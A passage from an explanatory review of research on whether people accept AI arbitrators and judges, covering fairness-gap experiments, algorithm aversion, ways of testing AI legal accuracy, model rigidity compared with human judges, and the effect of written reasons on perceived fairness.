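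Participants rated how fair, unbiased, trustworthy and predictable the judge seemed on a scale from 1 to 9, and these ratings were averaged into a trust score. They also rated how likely they were to submit the case to the local court, on a scale from 1 to 11. In the first experiment, the human judge scored 6.64 for trust and the AI scored 5.71. Willingness to submit the case was 8.39 with the human judge and 5.61 with the AI. The second experiment produced nearly the same results. Participants were less willing to submit the case to an AI judge even though they expected it to be faster and cheaper.

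The drop in willingness was about a full standard deviation, roughly twice the drop in trust. This matters because arbitration depends on the parties' agreement. A contractor might regard an AI as reasonably fair and still choose a human if one is available. But each participant rated only one kind of judge and had no actual prices to compare, so the experiments cannot predict how many people would accept an AI arbitrator to save $3,000. Responses may also differ between a divorce and an invoice dispute, because a divorce is more personal.

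To test how much the kind of case matters, Yalcin and colleagues wrote three versions of the divorce. One was simple, one had technical complications such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and one had emotional complications such as the partner's mental health problems. Participants trusted the AI less in the emotional version than in the simple one, but technical complications did not significantly reduce their trust in it. In the second experiment, both kinds of complication reduced trust in the human judge. These differences were small compared with the overall preference for a human. People were also less willing to submit the case when an AI would decide it, and the type of complication did not significantly change the size of that effect.

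A dispute about whether a site manager ordered extra work looks more like the technical version, which would slightly favour an AI arbitrator. But Chen and colleagues found that the fairness gap between human and AI decision-makers did not differ significantly between a case about a smudged lens and a manslaughter sentencing, although sentencing involves much more moral judgment. The type of case may matter less than people's reluctance to let a machine impose a decision at all. A 2018 study by the legal scholar Ayelet Sela, cited by Yalcin and colleagues, fits this explanation. People viewed procedural justice positively when software acted as a mediator and negatively when it acted as an arbitrator.

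### Differences between groups of people

Black Americans report less trust in the courts than White Americans do, so they might be more willing to accept a judge's use of AI. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) examined this with 1,800 participants, about a third each Black, Hispanic and White. Participants read about a judge who set bail or passed sentence by relying on expertise alone, on expertise combined with an AI tool, or entirely on the tool.

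On a five-point scale of procedural justice, the judge who used expertise alone scored 3.44, the one who combined expertise with AI scored 3.35, and the one who relied fully on AI scored 3.21. These differences may be small partly because only one of the scale's four questions was about the judge in the story. The others were about judges in general, and a single story is less likely to change opinions about them. A more direct measure produced a much larger difference. Participants picked words to describe the judge, whose score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. The average fell from 7.20 for expertise alone to 1.41 for full reliance on AI.

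Black participants gave an average procedural justice rating of 3.39, compared with 3.32 for White participants and 3.30 for Hispanic participants. Fine and colleagues interpret this as greater openness to AI-assisted decisions, but the averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, so they mainly reflect how people rated judges overall. Greater openness in one group would mean a smaller drop in that group's ratings when the judge used AI. The drop did not differ significantly between groups, so the results do not establish that Black participants are generally more favourable to AI in court. Race may still matter in some kinds of case, because the study found a significant interaction between race, the judge's method and whether the decision was about bail or sentencing.

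*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They saw machine decisions as less fair than human ones. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed the gap among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. An institution that looked only at average ratings for its AI arbitrator could miss such differences between groups.

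In Germany, people's opinion of the courts did not predict their opinion of AI. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read about a landlord and a tenant who fail to settle a dispute and go to court, where a generative AI tool resolves it. The researchers call this legal mediation, although the tool replaces the human judge and its decision might or might not be binding. They then asked respondents whether the benefits of using AI this way outweighed the risks.

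Respondents who believed AI recommendations are generally fair were more positive, as were those with higher education. Those who thought the German legal system unfair were no more willing to accept AI than those who thought it fair. Age, gender, political position, use of generative AI and experience of discrimination made no significant difference either. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation, so demographics would be a poor predictor of whether a particular party will accept an AI arbitrator.

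### Whether better AI has closed the gap

These data predate ChatGPT, which introduced language models to a mass audience in November 2022. Chen and colleagues collected theirs in 2020 and 2021, and Yalcin and colleagues published theirs in April 2022. Participants who doubted a machine's accuracy in 2020 may have had a realistic view of the technology. In 2022 Chen and colleagues could still cite reading systems whose accuracy fell from over 75% to 7% when researchers inserted ungrammatical distractions into a passage. The algorithm in the bail story also had a much narrower job than an arbitrator, since it used machine learning to predict whether John would flee or reoffend and did not have to read two sides' arguments and draft a reasoned award.

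If those doubts caused much of the gap, it should shrink as people see better systems, but later researchers still find a gap. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) compared identical assessments under different labels and found the result stated in their title, *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*. Besides the 2026 experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 264 people evaluated a legal decision after being told different things about who had made it. They rated decisions by an AI judge lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats people.

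Some studies don't find this gap. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people about punishments for leaving dog waste on a public road or setting fire to dry grass. On a seven-point scale, they rated the punishment's fairness at 5.16 when a judge imposed it and 5.01 when an AI did, which was not a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the gap, because participants rated the punishment, not the procedure. If ratings varied as much as in the bail experiment, a sample that small would also miss a half-point gap about half the time. Yalcin and colleagues cite a stronger exception, a 2020 study in which Natali Helberger and colleagues found that people may consider automated decision-makers fairer than human ones.

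It is harder to tell whether the gap has narrowed, because researchers have used different scenarios, questions and scales. Repeating the 2021 bail experiment with the same wording would give a clearer answer. A second version could replace the bail algorithm with a current language model that reads both sides' documents, since people may expect different things from the two.

The German survey by Kieslich and colleagues asked whether the benefits of using generative AI to resolve disputes outweigh the risks. The average answer was 3.28 out of 5, just above the midpoint and almost the same as the 3.29 for AI that only provides legal advice. Respondents did not rate a human judge, so the survey cannot measure a fairness gap between the two, and someone can think AI has net benefits while still preferring a person.

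When respondents described the risks of AI dispute resolution in their own words, they most often mentioned errors, which fits the importance of accuracy in the mediation analysis. The second most common concern was the lack of a human element, with one person writing that AI "cannot fully grasp the individual, emotional, and social aspects of a conflict." This concern was less prominent in the bail experiment, where beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for only 12% of the gap. People may mention the human element because it is an easy objection to put into words. Or they may mean something that a question about understanding John's perspective did not capture, such as wanting the person who rules against them to be someone who could have been in their position.

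## The view that accuracy earns acceptance

Most people who take a dispute to an arbitrator want the right decision. If an AI system made fewer mistakes than human arbitrators, parties might come to prefer it, whatever they think of machines now. On this view, much of the fairness gap reflects doubts about how good the machines are, and a good enough record would remove those doubts.

Some evidence supports this view. Sevier found that people care most about truth when a dispute is about who did what, as in the $40,000 claim. In Chen and colleagues' bail experiment, expected accuracy accounted for more of the gap than any other belief they measured. Algorithms also have a long record of predicting better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10%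 on average.

Companies that sell AI arbitration make the same argument. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say their product, Arbitrus.ai, "performs just as well as human arbitrators" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They expect private AI arbitration to gradually outcompete public courts.

If the view is right, people who watch an algorithm outperform a human should choose the algorithm. Companies that agree on an arbitrator before any dispute should also want the more accurate one, since neither knows which side it will be on. After a dispute arises, accuracy appeals less to a party that knows it is in the wrong. Suppose the contractor knows that its site manager ordered the extra work. It can expect to pay $34,000 with an arbitrator who is right 85% of the time, and $38,000 with one who is right 95% of the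 time. The $4,000 difference is more than the $3,000 it might save in fees.

### What people do after an algorithm makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the prediction about choice in five studies with about 2,400 people. In one, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' data, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Depending on their group, participants first saw how well the model did on 15 applicants, how well they did themselves, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

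People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on this task and 90–97% larger on another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and the model did better for 610 of them. These 741 were among the least likely to choose it. Even when the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better, the drop was significant in three of the four studies.

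People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern also held when the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts. This comparison is closer to arbitration, where neither option is the party's own judgment.

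This contradicts the simplest form of the accuracy view, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to accuracy. The model's forecasts in the admissions task were off by about 22 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would choose a model with a large enough advantage, for example if they saw it get every forecast right.

The effect in arbitration is harder to predict, because the parties learn who won but nobody shows them the right answer. A contractor that believes nobody ordered the work will regard a $40,000 award as a mistake, even if the award is sound. If people forgive a human's apparent mistakes more readily than a machine's, an AI arbitrator could lose parties' confidence even when it decides correctly. The forecasting studies did not test this, since their participants saw real errors.

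People also tend to think that algorithms weigh information more consistently, and that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions to a rule. A party to a legal dispute often thinks its own case is an exception. If people are averse to algorithms because they worry that exceptions will be missed, a chance to intervene might help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast students' results on a mathematics test and told them that a model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose to use the model was 32% when they had to leave its forecasts unchanged and 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

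The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could, 71% chose it whether they could move each forecast by 10 percentiles or by 5, and 68% chose it when they could move each forecast by only 2. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts on average, because more of them used it.

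The AAA already gives parties a little control by letting them correct the AI's summaries. But a forecaster who adjusts a model affects only their own bonus, while a contractor and subcontractor in a dispute would adjust the award in opposite directions. The forecasting result is also a little worrying. If a nearly meaningless adjustment wins over almost as many people as a substantial one, an institution could raise its AI arbitrator's perceived legitimacy, but not its warranted legitimacy, by adding a comment box that almost never changes the outcome.

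### Taking advice from an algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments that found the opposite of aversion. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance someone moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who first values a piece of work at $20,000, hears an estimate of $40,000 and settles on $30,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People favoured the algorithm even though they could not see how it worked and generally gave too little weight to advice of any kind.

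The two sets of results are compatible. In the forecasting studies, people who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, so they too began with some appreciation. Moreover, a person who receives advice still makes the final decision, whereas an arbitrator decides for the parties. Experiments on advice are therefore better evidence of whether a human arbitrator would rely on an AI's draft than of whether the contractor would accept the award.

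In Japan, citizens and professional judges decide serious criminal cases together. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) tested whether mock jurors there preferred a judge's advice to an AI's. Participants read about a murder and learned that either the judge or the AI, chosen at random, recommended prison and the other recommended a suspended sentence. They then gave their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

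Participants' answers did not change significantly with the judge's recommendation in either of two experiments, as they would have if participants had deferred to the judge. The final analyses included 787 and 860 people. The facts of the case affected answers much more. The average answer was 3.43 when the defendant had killed a husband who regularly beat her, and 5.20 when she had killed a sick husband because she was fed up with caring for him.

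Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much consideration as a judge's. But the results would look the same if participants had ignored both opinions, because the two always pointed in opposite directions and nobody read the case without a recommendation. The main analysis also excluded about half of the people recruited because they failed at least one attention check, although the checks were about details of the story.

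### Accuracy without an answer key

The forecasting studies could compare each prediction with what happened, but most arbitrations have no comparable outcome to check a decision against. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They chose that subject partly because it has fairly clear benchmarks, while the legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is intrinsically difficult to measure. Even with those benchmarks, comparisons of algorithms with human judges have given mixed results.

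In the $40,000 case, "correct" could mean several things. The site manager either asked for the extra work or didn't, but there may be no record of the conversation. An arbitrator could draw the most reasonable conclusion from the emails and the site log and still be wrong about what happened. There are also the questions of whether the manager had legal authority to commit the contractor and how much the work was worth. Researchers who want to know whether an AI decides such cases correctly have to use a substitute for known right answers.

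One way to test an AI arbitrator's accuracy is to compare its conclusion with that of a panel of experienced arbitrators given the same file. This at least catches bad work that reads well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement appeals. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners' comments included "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Newer models would probably do better, but there is still a case for having experts read the output.

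Agreement with a panel of arbitrators is an imperfect measure of an AI's accuracy. Three of five arbitrators might award the subcontractor $40,000, while one awards $25,000 and one awards nothing. An AI that matches the majority is wrong whenever the majority is wrong. Measuring agreement also underrates an AI that is more accurate than the panel. Suppose a panel answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's is right 95% of the time. They will agree in only 86% of cases: 85.5% in which both are right and 0.5% in which both are wrong. A system that copied all the panel's answers, including its mistakes, would score 100% despite being less accurate than the AI.

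How agreement is measured also matters, because a correlation doesn't show whether two sets of awards match in amount. The University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that Eric Posner, a law professor there, found a "very high correlation" between his grades for a contracts exam and ChatGPT's. This means that they ranked the papers in a similar order. If an AI always awarded 20% less than a panel, its awards would correlate perfectly with the panel's, but the subcontractor would get $32,000 instead of $40,000.

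Some questions about how to apply settled rules have right answers. For example, if a subcontract requires notice of a claim within 21 days and the subcontractor gave notice on day 30, the notice was late. Researchers can write many such questions and count an AI's mistakes. This works well for deadlines and arithmetic, but parties seldom pay an arbitrator to settle a question that has a clear answer. They are more likely to disagree about whether the manager's email, "go ahead and we'll sort it out later", was an order.

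A third option is to test whether a decision fits earlier ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests training a model on past cases and their outcomes to check whether a judge's new decision is consistent with the trend. An arbitral institution could do this with its own awards. But a consistent decision can still be wrong if the earlier ones were wrong, and someone still has to decide which earlier cases are similar. A dispute over an oral order for extra work might resemble other disputes about oral orders, or other disputes between the same two companies, and the two groups could support different results.

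An AI system can also give consistent answers that differ from those of other systems. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated when a breach would be profitable, so the difference probably came from how much weight they gave to keeping promises. Rizner, who works for a legal technology company, suggests that parties who expect AI to help with decisions name a particular model in advance. The experiment tested advice to clients rather than decisions in cases, but testing either model only for consistency would have missed the disagreement.

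To test accuracy on the factual part of a dispute, researchers could write the full history of an imaginary building project, including what the site manager said. They could then give human arbitrators and an AI only the documents that such a project would leave behind, and check their findings against the history. Invented files would probably be tidier than real ones, and the method would not settle what a contract means, but parties could compare the AI's error rate directly with the humans', which the current substitutes do not allow.

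### Comparisons with human judges

Some researchers test whether a model decides as judges do, rather than whether it is correct. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant in an international war crimes trial. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point.

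Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, but the professional judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success. They called it a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules and considers little else.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed a further experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner thought this apparent strength might be a weakness. Students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

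*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found similar rigidity on a larger scale. Its six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

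Those models are now well behind the most capable ones. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases from a collection spanning 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. Over 128 cases, the researchers withheld the real outcome from the models and measured which of the three judgments each model's decision was closest to.

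| Model | Actual judgment | Rigid alternative | Unsupported alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

Tu and colleagues point out that when the commercial models in the top four rows make mistakes, they tend to choose the rigid alternative. GPT-5.6 missed eight cases and chose the rigid alternative in seven of them. But the stronger models are no more rigid overall than the weaker ones. They make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and most of the remaining mistakes are rigid. Formalism may therefore be a smaller problem than the experiments with GPT-4o suggested.

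These results come from criminal cases, and accuracy here means agreement with the court's decision. GPT-5.6 also matched the exact sentence in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly high given that judges often differ on sentencing. The recordings were already public, so the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, even though the researchers changed the participants' names.

For some critics, even perfect accuracy would not be enough. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any human or computer can put words on a page, but that it takes something more to make those words a legitimate act of legal interpretation. A defender of the accuracy view could reply that if the contractor owes the subcontractor $40,000, the subcontractor would gain little from a more legitimate interpretation that left it unpaid. This reply is strong when the result is clearly right, but weaker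 in a close case, where nobody can show that one result is more accurate than the other. Posner said of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### When the contract asks what is reasonable

Posner and Saran acknowledge that their model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and ask whether that made it a better or worse judge. In arbitration, the answer depends partly on what the parties asked for. Suppose the subcontractor is a family firm that will go bankrupt without the $40,000. Unless the parties authorized a decision based on general fairness, an arbitrator who awards the firm the money to save it makes a mistake, and an AI that ignores the bankruptcy is more accurate.

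But contracts and the law that governs them often make the circumstances relevant. Suppose the subcontract says that the contractor will pay for extra work only if it gave a written order, but the site manager had approved four earlier extras by phone and the contractor had paid for all of them. In many legal systems, a party can lose the right to insist on such a clause by repeatedly ignoring it. An arbitrator who looks only at the clause and rejects the claim without considering that possibility has got the law wrong. The same is true if the contract promises a "reasonable" price for extra work and the arbitrator applies a standard markup without considering how difficult the job was.

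In law, a standard is a requirement that needs judgment, such as reasonable care, unlike a fixed rule such as a speed limit. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how models handle standards. They put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models released in 2024 and 2025, and surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and half ideal ones. The models' answers generally tracked people's. On how many weeks late a building project could reasonably be, the models' and people's answers did not differ significantly.

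The models and people differed on the reasonable amount of unexpected extra cost in a $10,000 building contract. A randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one about 22% of the time, counting ties as half. At least half of the models' answers were the same figure, while people's answers were typically about $500 from the median. Patel and colleagues conclude that on some questions the models treated a standard as if it were a rule. For example, nearly all of the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home.

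An arbitrator would have a file of evidence, whereas these models were given one sentence and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. The experiment therefore measured their starting assumptions, which could still matter when there is little evidence. If an AI starts with a low estimate of what extra work should cost, a subcontractor with few documents may struggle to raise it.

It is also unclear whose idea of reasonableness an AI should match. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks whether models can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. A later version, *The Generative Reasonable Person*, used nearly 10,000 simulated responses to repeat three published experiments. When judging negligence, the models gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, contrary to textbook accounts of the law. This suggests models can pick up more than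 the official rules. But the public's view is a poor guide to a reasonable price for moving a steel beam, and an arbitrator would do better to look at what local builders charge.

### Whether consistency helps

Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation among models than among people. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that more consistent decisions need not be more acceptable. In their view, people welcome consistency in technical tasks such as document review, but in court decisions they want someone to consider the particulars of their case, and uniform treatment can feel like a refusal to do so.

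As evidence, Zhang and Xu compile surveys of different groups. One found that 79% of lawyers use AI tools, while in another, 96% of legal professionals thought letting AI represent clients in court would go too far. These figures show that people accept AI for some tasks and not for others, but they don't show that consistency is the reason, because none of the surveys compared a more consistent system with a less consistent one. People might object to an AI advocate because they expect it to make mistakes. A better test would tell participants how often an arbitrator gives the same answer to the same facts, and vary that number separately from its error rate.

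The parties may not even notice that an AI rules consistently. The AAA and a contractor with 200 similar disputes can compare hundreds of awards, but the subcontractor sees only one. If it loses, it will take little comfort from knowing that the system would have ruled against every other firm in the same position.

The distribution of a consistent system's mistakes also matters. Suppose human arbitrators decide 100 out of 1,000 construction disputes wrongly, with the mistakes scattered across every kind of case. An AI gets only 50 wrong, half as many, but all 50 are claims by subcontractors who relied on a spoken order. If 60 such claims had a good legal basis, the AI rejected most of them, and a subcontractor with nothing in writing would be foolish to choose it. The overall error rate would not show this, so parties would need to know how often the system is wrong in disputes like their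 own.

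## The view that open reasoning earns acceptance

A losing party usually wants to know why it lost its own case, and an error rate across many cases doesn't explain that. Perhaps the contractor would accept an order to pay $40,000 if it could read the grounds and check them against the file. It might still disagree, but it would know which finding decided the case and what evidence the arbitrator relied on. Without the grounds, it couldn't tell whether the arbitrator misread the site log or never opened the exhibits.

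### What a party could learn

People who ask for transparency in AI arbitration may want any of four things:

- Disclosure of AI use: the contractor learns that software drafted the award.
- Disclosure of method: it learns how the system works in general, such as what data trained it and how testers checked it.
- Reasons for the award: it learns why it lost, for example because an email from the site manager on 3 March ordered the work.
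- Testing with changed facts: it can find out whether it would have won without that email.

A provider can offer one of these without the others. It could publish a long account of its training methods and still issue one-line awards. The AAA discloses the use of AI and publishes a general description of its method, and its awards can give reasons too.

An AI arbitrator could be more open than a human one because its decisions can be tested with changed facts. A human arbitrator can only guess how they would have ruled without the email, because they can't forget it, but software can decide the same file again with the email removed. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so someone would have to run each version several times. If the contractor lost 19 of 20 runs with the email and 4 of 20 without it, the email mattered a great deal. The test would explain only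 the AI's draft, though, and the human arbitrator might have changed it.

The form of the explanation seems to matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four groups of people who worked with an AI's predictions. One group got no explanation, another saw how much each factor had counted, a third learned of a single change that would have altered the prediction, and a fourth got a range of such changes. Only the range did significantly better than no explanation, both for understanding the model and for the trust people showed in it. In a dispute over late notice, a single change would be "notice on day 20 would have been in time", and a range would be "any notice up to day 21 would have been in time", which is more useful because it reveals the rule.

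### Awards with and without reasons

Reasons are the most familiar kind of openness, but arbitrators often give none. The US Supreme Court stated in 1960 that arbitrators have no obligation to give reasons (Horton 2024, *Forced Robot Arbitration*). Among arbitration providers, the AAA's consumer rules and JAMS's streamlined rules call for a concise written explanation unless the parties agree otherwise, while National Arbitration and Mediation requires a written award but no reasons. Horton adds that a company can remove the default requirement with a single line of fine print.

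In court, written reasons help to justify the state's use of power and guide judges in later cases. Arbitration is private and seldom produces precedent, so the reasons in an award mainly serve the two parties. A contractor, for example, can see which of its arguments failed and change its paperwork before the next project. Reasons may also show whether the arbitrator decided the question the parties submitted, which matters if the loser claims that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. Writing the reasons may also help the arbitrator catch mistakes, such as treating an email that only asked for a price as an order.

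Parties to a small claim may waive written reasons to save the money a human arbitrator would charge for writing them. Horton argues that an AI's inability to explain itself might therefore be fatal in a court but "would hardly raise an eyebrow" in arbitration. He is probably right about what American law allows. But parties might still reject an unexplained award from software, because those who waive a human arbitrator's reasons may be relying on that person's experience and reputation.

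Horton was also writing about systems that predict outcomes without being able to explain them. A language model can write ten pages of reasons at almost no cost, so saving money is no longer much of an excuse for issuing an award without them. It is harder to establish whether the reasons are good and whether they actually produced the decision.

### The argument that humans are opaque too

Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association and a former chief justice of Michigan, argues in the association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* (2025) that critics hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. People rely on judges and arbitrators every day without seeing how they reach their conclusions, she says, while developers can build AI systems that others can audit.

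She went further in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, an interview from early 2026, where she asked anyone who objects to AI "as opposed to what?" Nobody can see the reasoning in a judge's brain, she said, and many trial and appeal rulings come with no written opinion. When she reviewed about 2,000 applications a year on Michigan's highest court, she often found that the lower court had ignored one of the issues.

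McCormack runs the organization that sells the AI arbitrator, so she has an interest in the answer, but her comparison is fair. The contractor's alternative is a human arbitrator who may explain little, and an AI that gave full reasons would be an improvement.

Much of the argument concerns what an AI system could disclose, but in the AAA's service the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The contractor receives a signed award, as it would from a human. Records that only the AAA can read may help it improve the system, but the contractor has to take the AAA's word for what they contain. McCormack told The Verge that John Choi, a law professor, had tested the system against human performance with excellent results, and that a paper would follow. An outside test like this is useful evidence about the system's general performance, but it can't explain why one contractor lost. Gowling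 WLG warns that the opacity of AI could remain a problem in complex legal reasoning even where the AAA does provide explanations.

### What reasons do to fairness ratings

The best evidence that reasons help comes from Henning and Langenbach's experiment on decisions by public authorities. Participants, who matched the German population in age, gender and education, each read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another reception centre, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. After each story, they saw the authority's decision in a letter that either was signed by an official or stated that the process was fully automated.

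The researchers also varied the reasons. Some participants saw only the result. Others saw one of four kinds of explanation, which in the daycare case were:

- An empty reason: the authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- A general rule: places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres.
- A changed fact: the rule, plus a statement that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
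- A cause: the rule, plus a statement that the centres she had chosen were full.

Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. Compared with giving no reason, the explanations raised the ratings by these amounts:

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | 0.39 | 0.30 |
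| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Changed fact | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. The human-AI fairness gap was 0.17 points when the letter gave a cause and 0.21 when it gave a changed fact, compared with more than 0.47 in every other version. In the asylum and university cases, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. In the robot court experiments, by contrast, an interpretable decision helped humans and algorithms about equally. One difference between the studies is that Henning and Langenbach's participants read the actual reason for a particular result.

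An AI arbitrator could easily write that kind of reason. However, nobody disputes that a daycare centre is full, while the contractor and subcontractor disagree about what an email meant. Henning and Langenbach acknowledge that they didn't test contested or discretionary decisions. Their participants were also judging bad news that someone else had received.

Other experiments have found that explanations do little for trust, or reduce it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested three programs that classified items correctly 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations never raised people's reported trust, and they lowered it for the most accurate program. People may have expected humanlike reasoning and been put off by statistical associations. This may be less of a problem for a language model, because its award would read like a person's reasoning.

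Too much detail can also lower trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes a 2016 experiment by Kizilcec on software that graded students' work. Explaining the grading procedure tended to raise trust, but adding the details of the calculation lowered it. The contractor might trust two pages on the decisive email more than forty pages on every exhibit.

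Good explanations should lower trust in a bad decision-maker, though an institution that wanted only high ratings would count that as a failure. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations mostly left trust in biased models unchanged, but people who saw explanations of a directly biased model became less confident that it worked well.

### Whether an empty explanation would do as well

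Henning and Langenbach's findings on empty reasons are a problem for the view that openness earns acceptance. A statement that the authority had followed the regulations contains almost no information, yet it raised the perceived fairness of human decisions nearly half as much as a real cause did. In the university case, participants rated a human decision with this empty reason about as fair as one with individual reasons. If people are reassured by anything that looks like an explanation, their acceptance is poor evidence that anyone explained the decision well.

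In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether people can tell useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In ten practice cases, one group got only the right answers. A second also got empty explanations from an AI, such as "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third got useful ones, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

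In the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones. The group without explanations missed it by 2.87 years, which was not significantly different from either. But the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. Asking parties whether they are happy with an arbitrator's reasons might therefore fail to separate good reasons from useless ones.

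The same problem affects studies that report success. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations raised people's sense that they understood charts about an AI model by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. But people can feel they understand something without understanding it. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it.

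One reason to think empty explanations would work less well for an AI arbitrator is that people seem to demand more from machines. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, the empty reason gave automated decisions only a quarter of the benefit of a real cause. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. But another study they cite found that empty and real explanations made a food recommendation system seem equally trustworthy. And because a human signs the AAA's awards, parties might accept an empty reason in them as readily as they would from a person.

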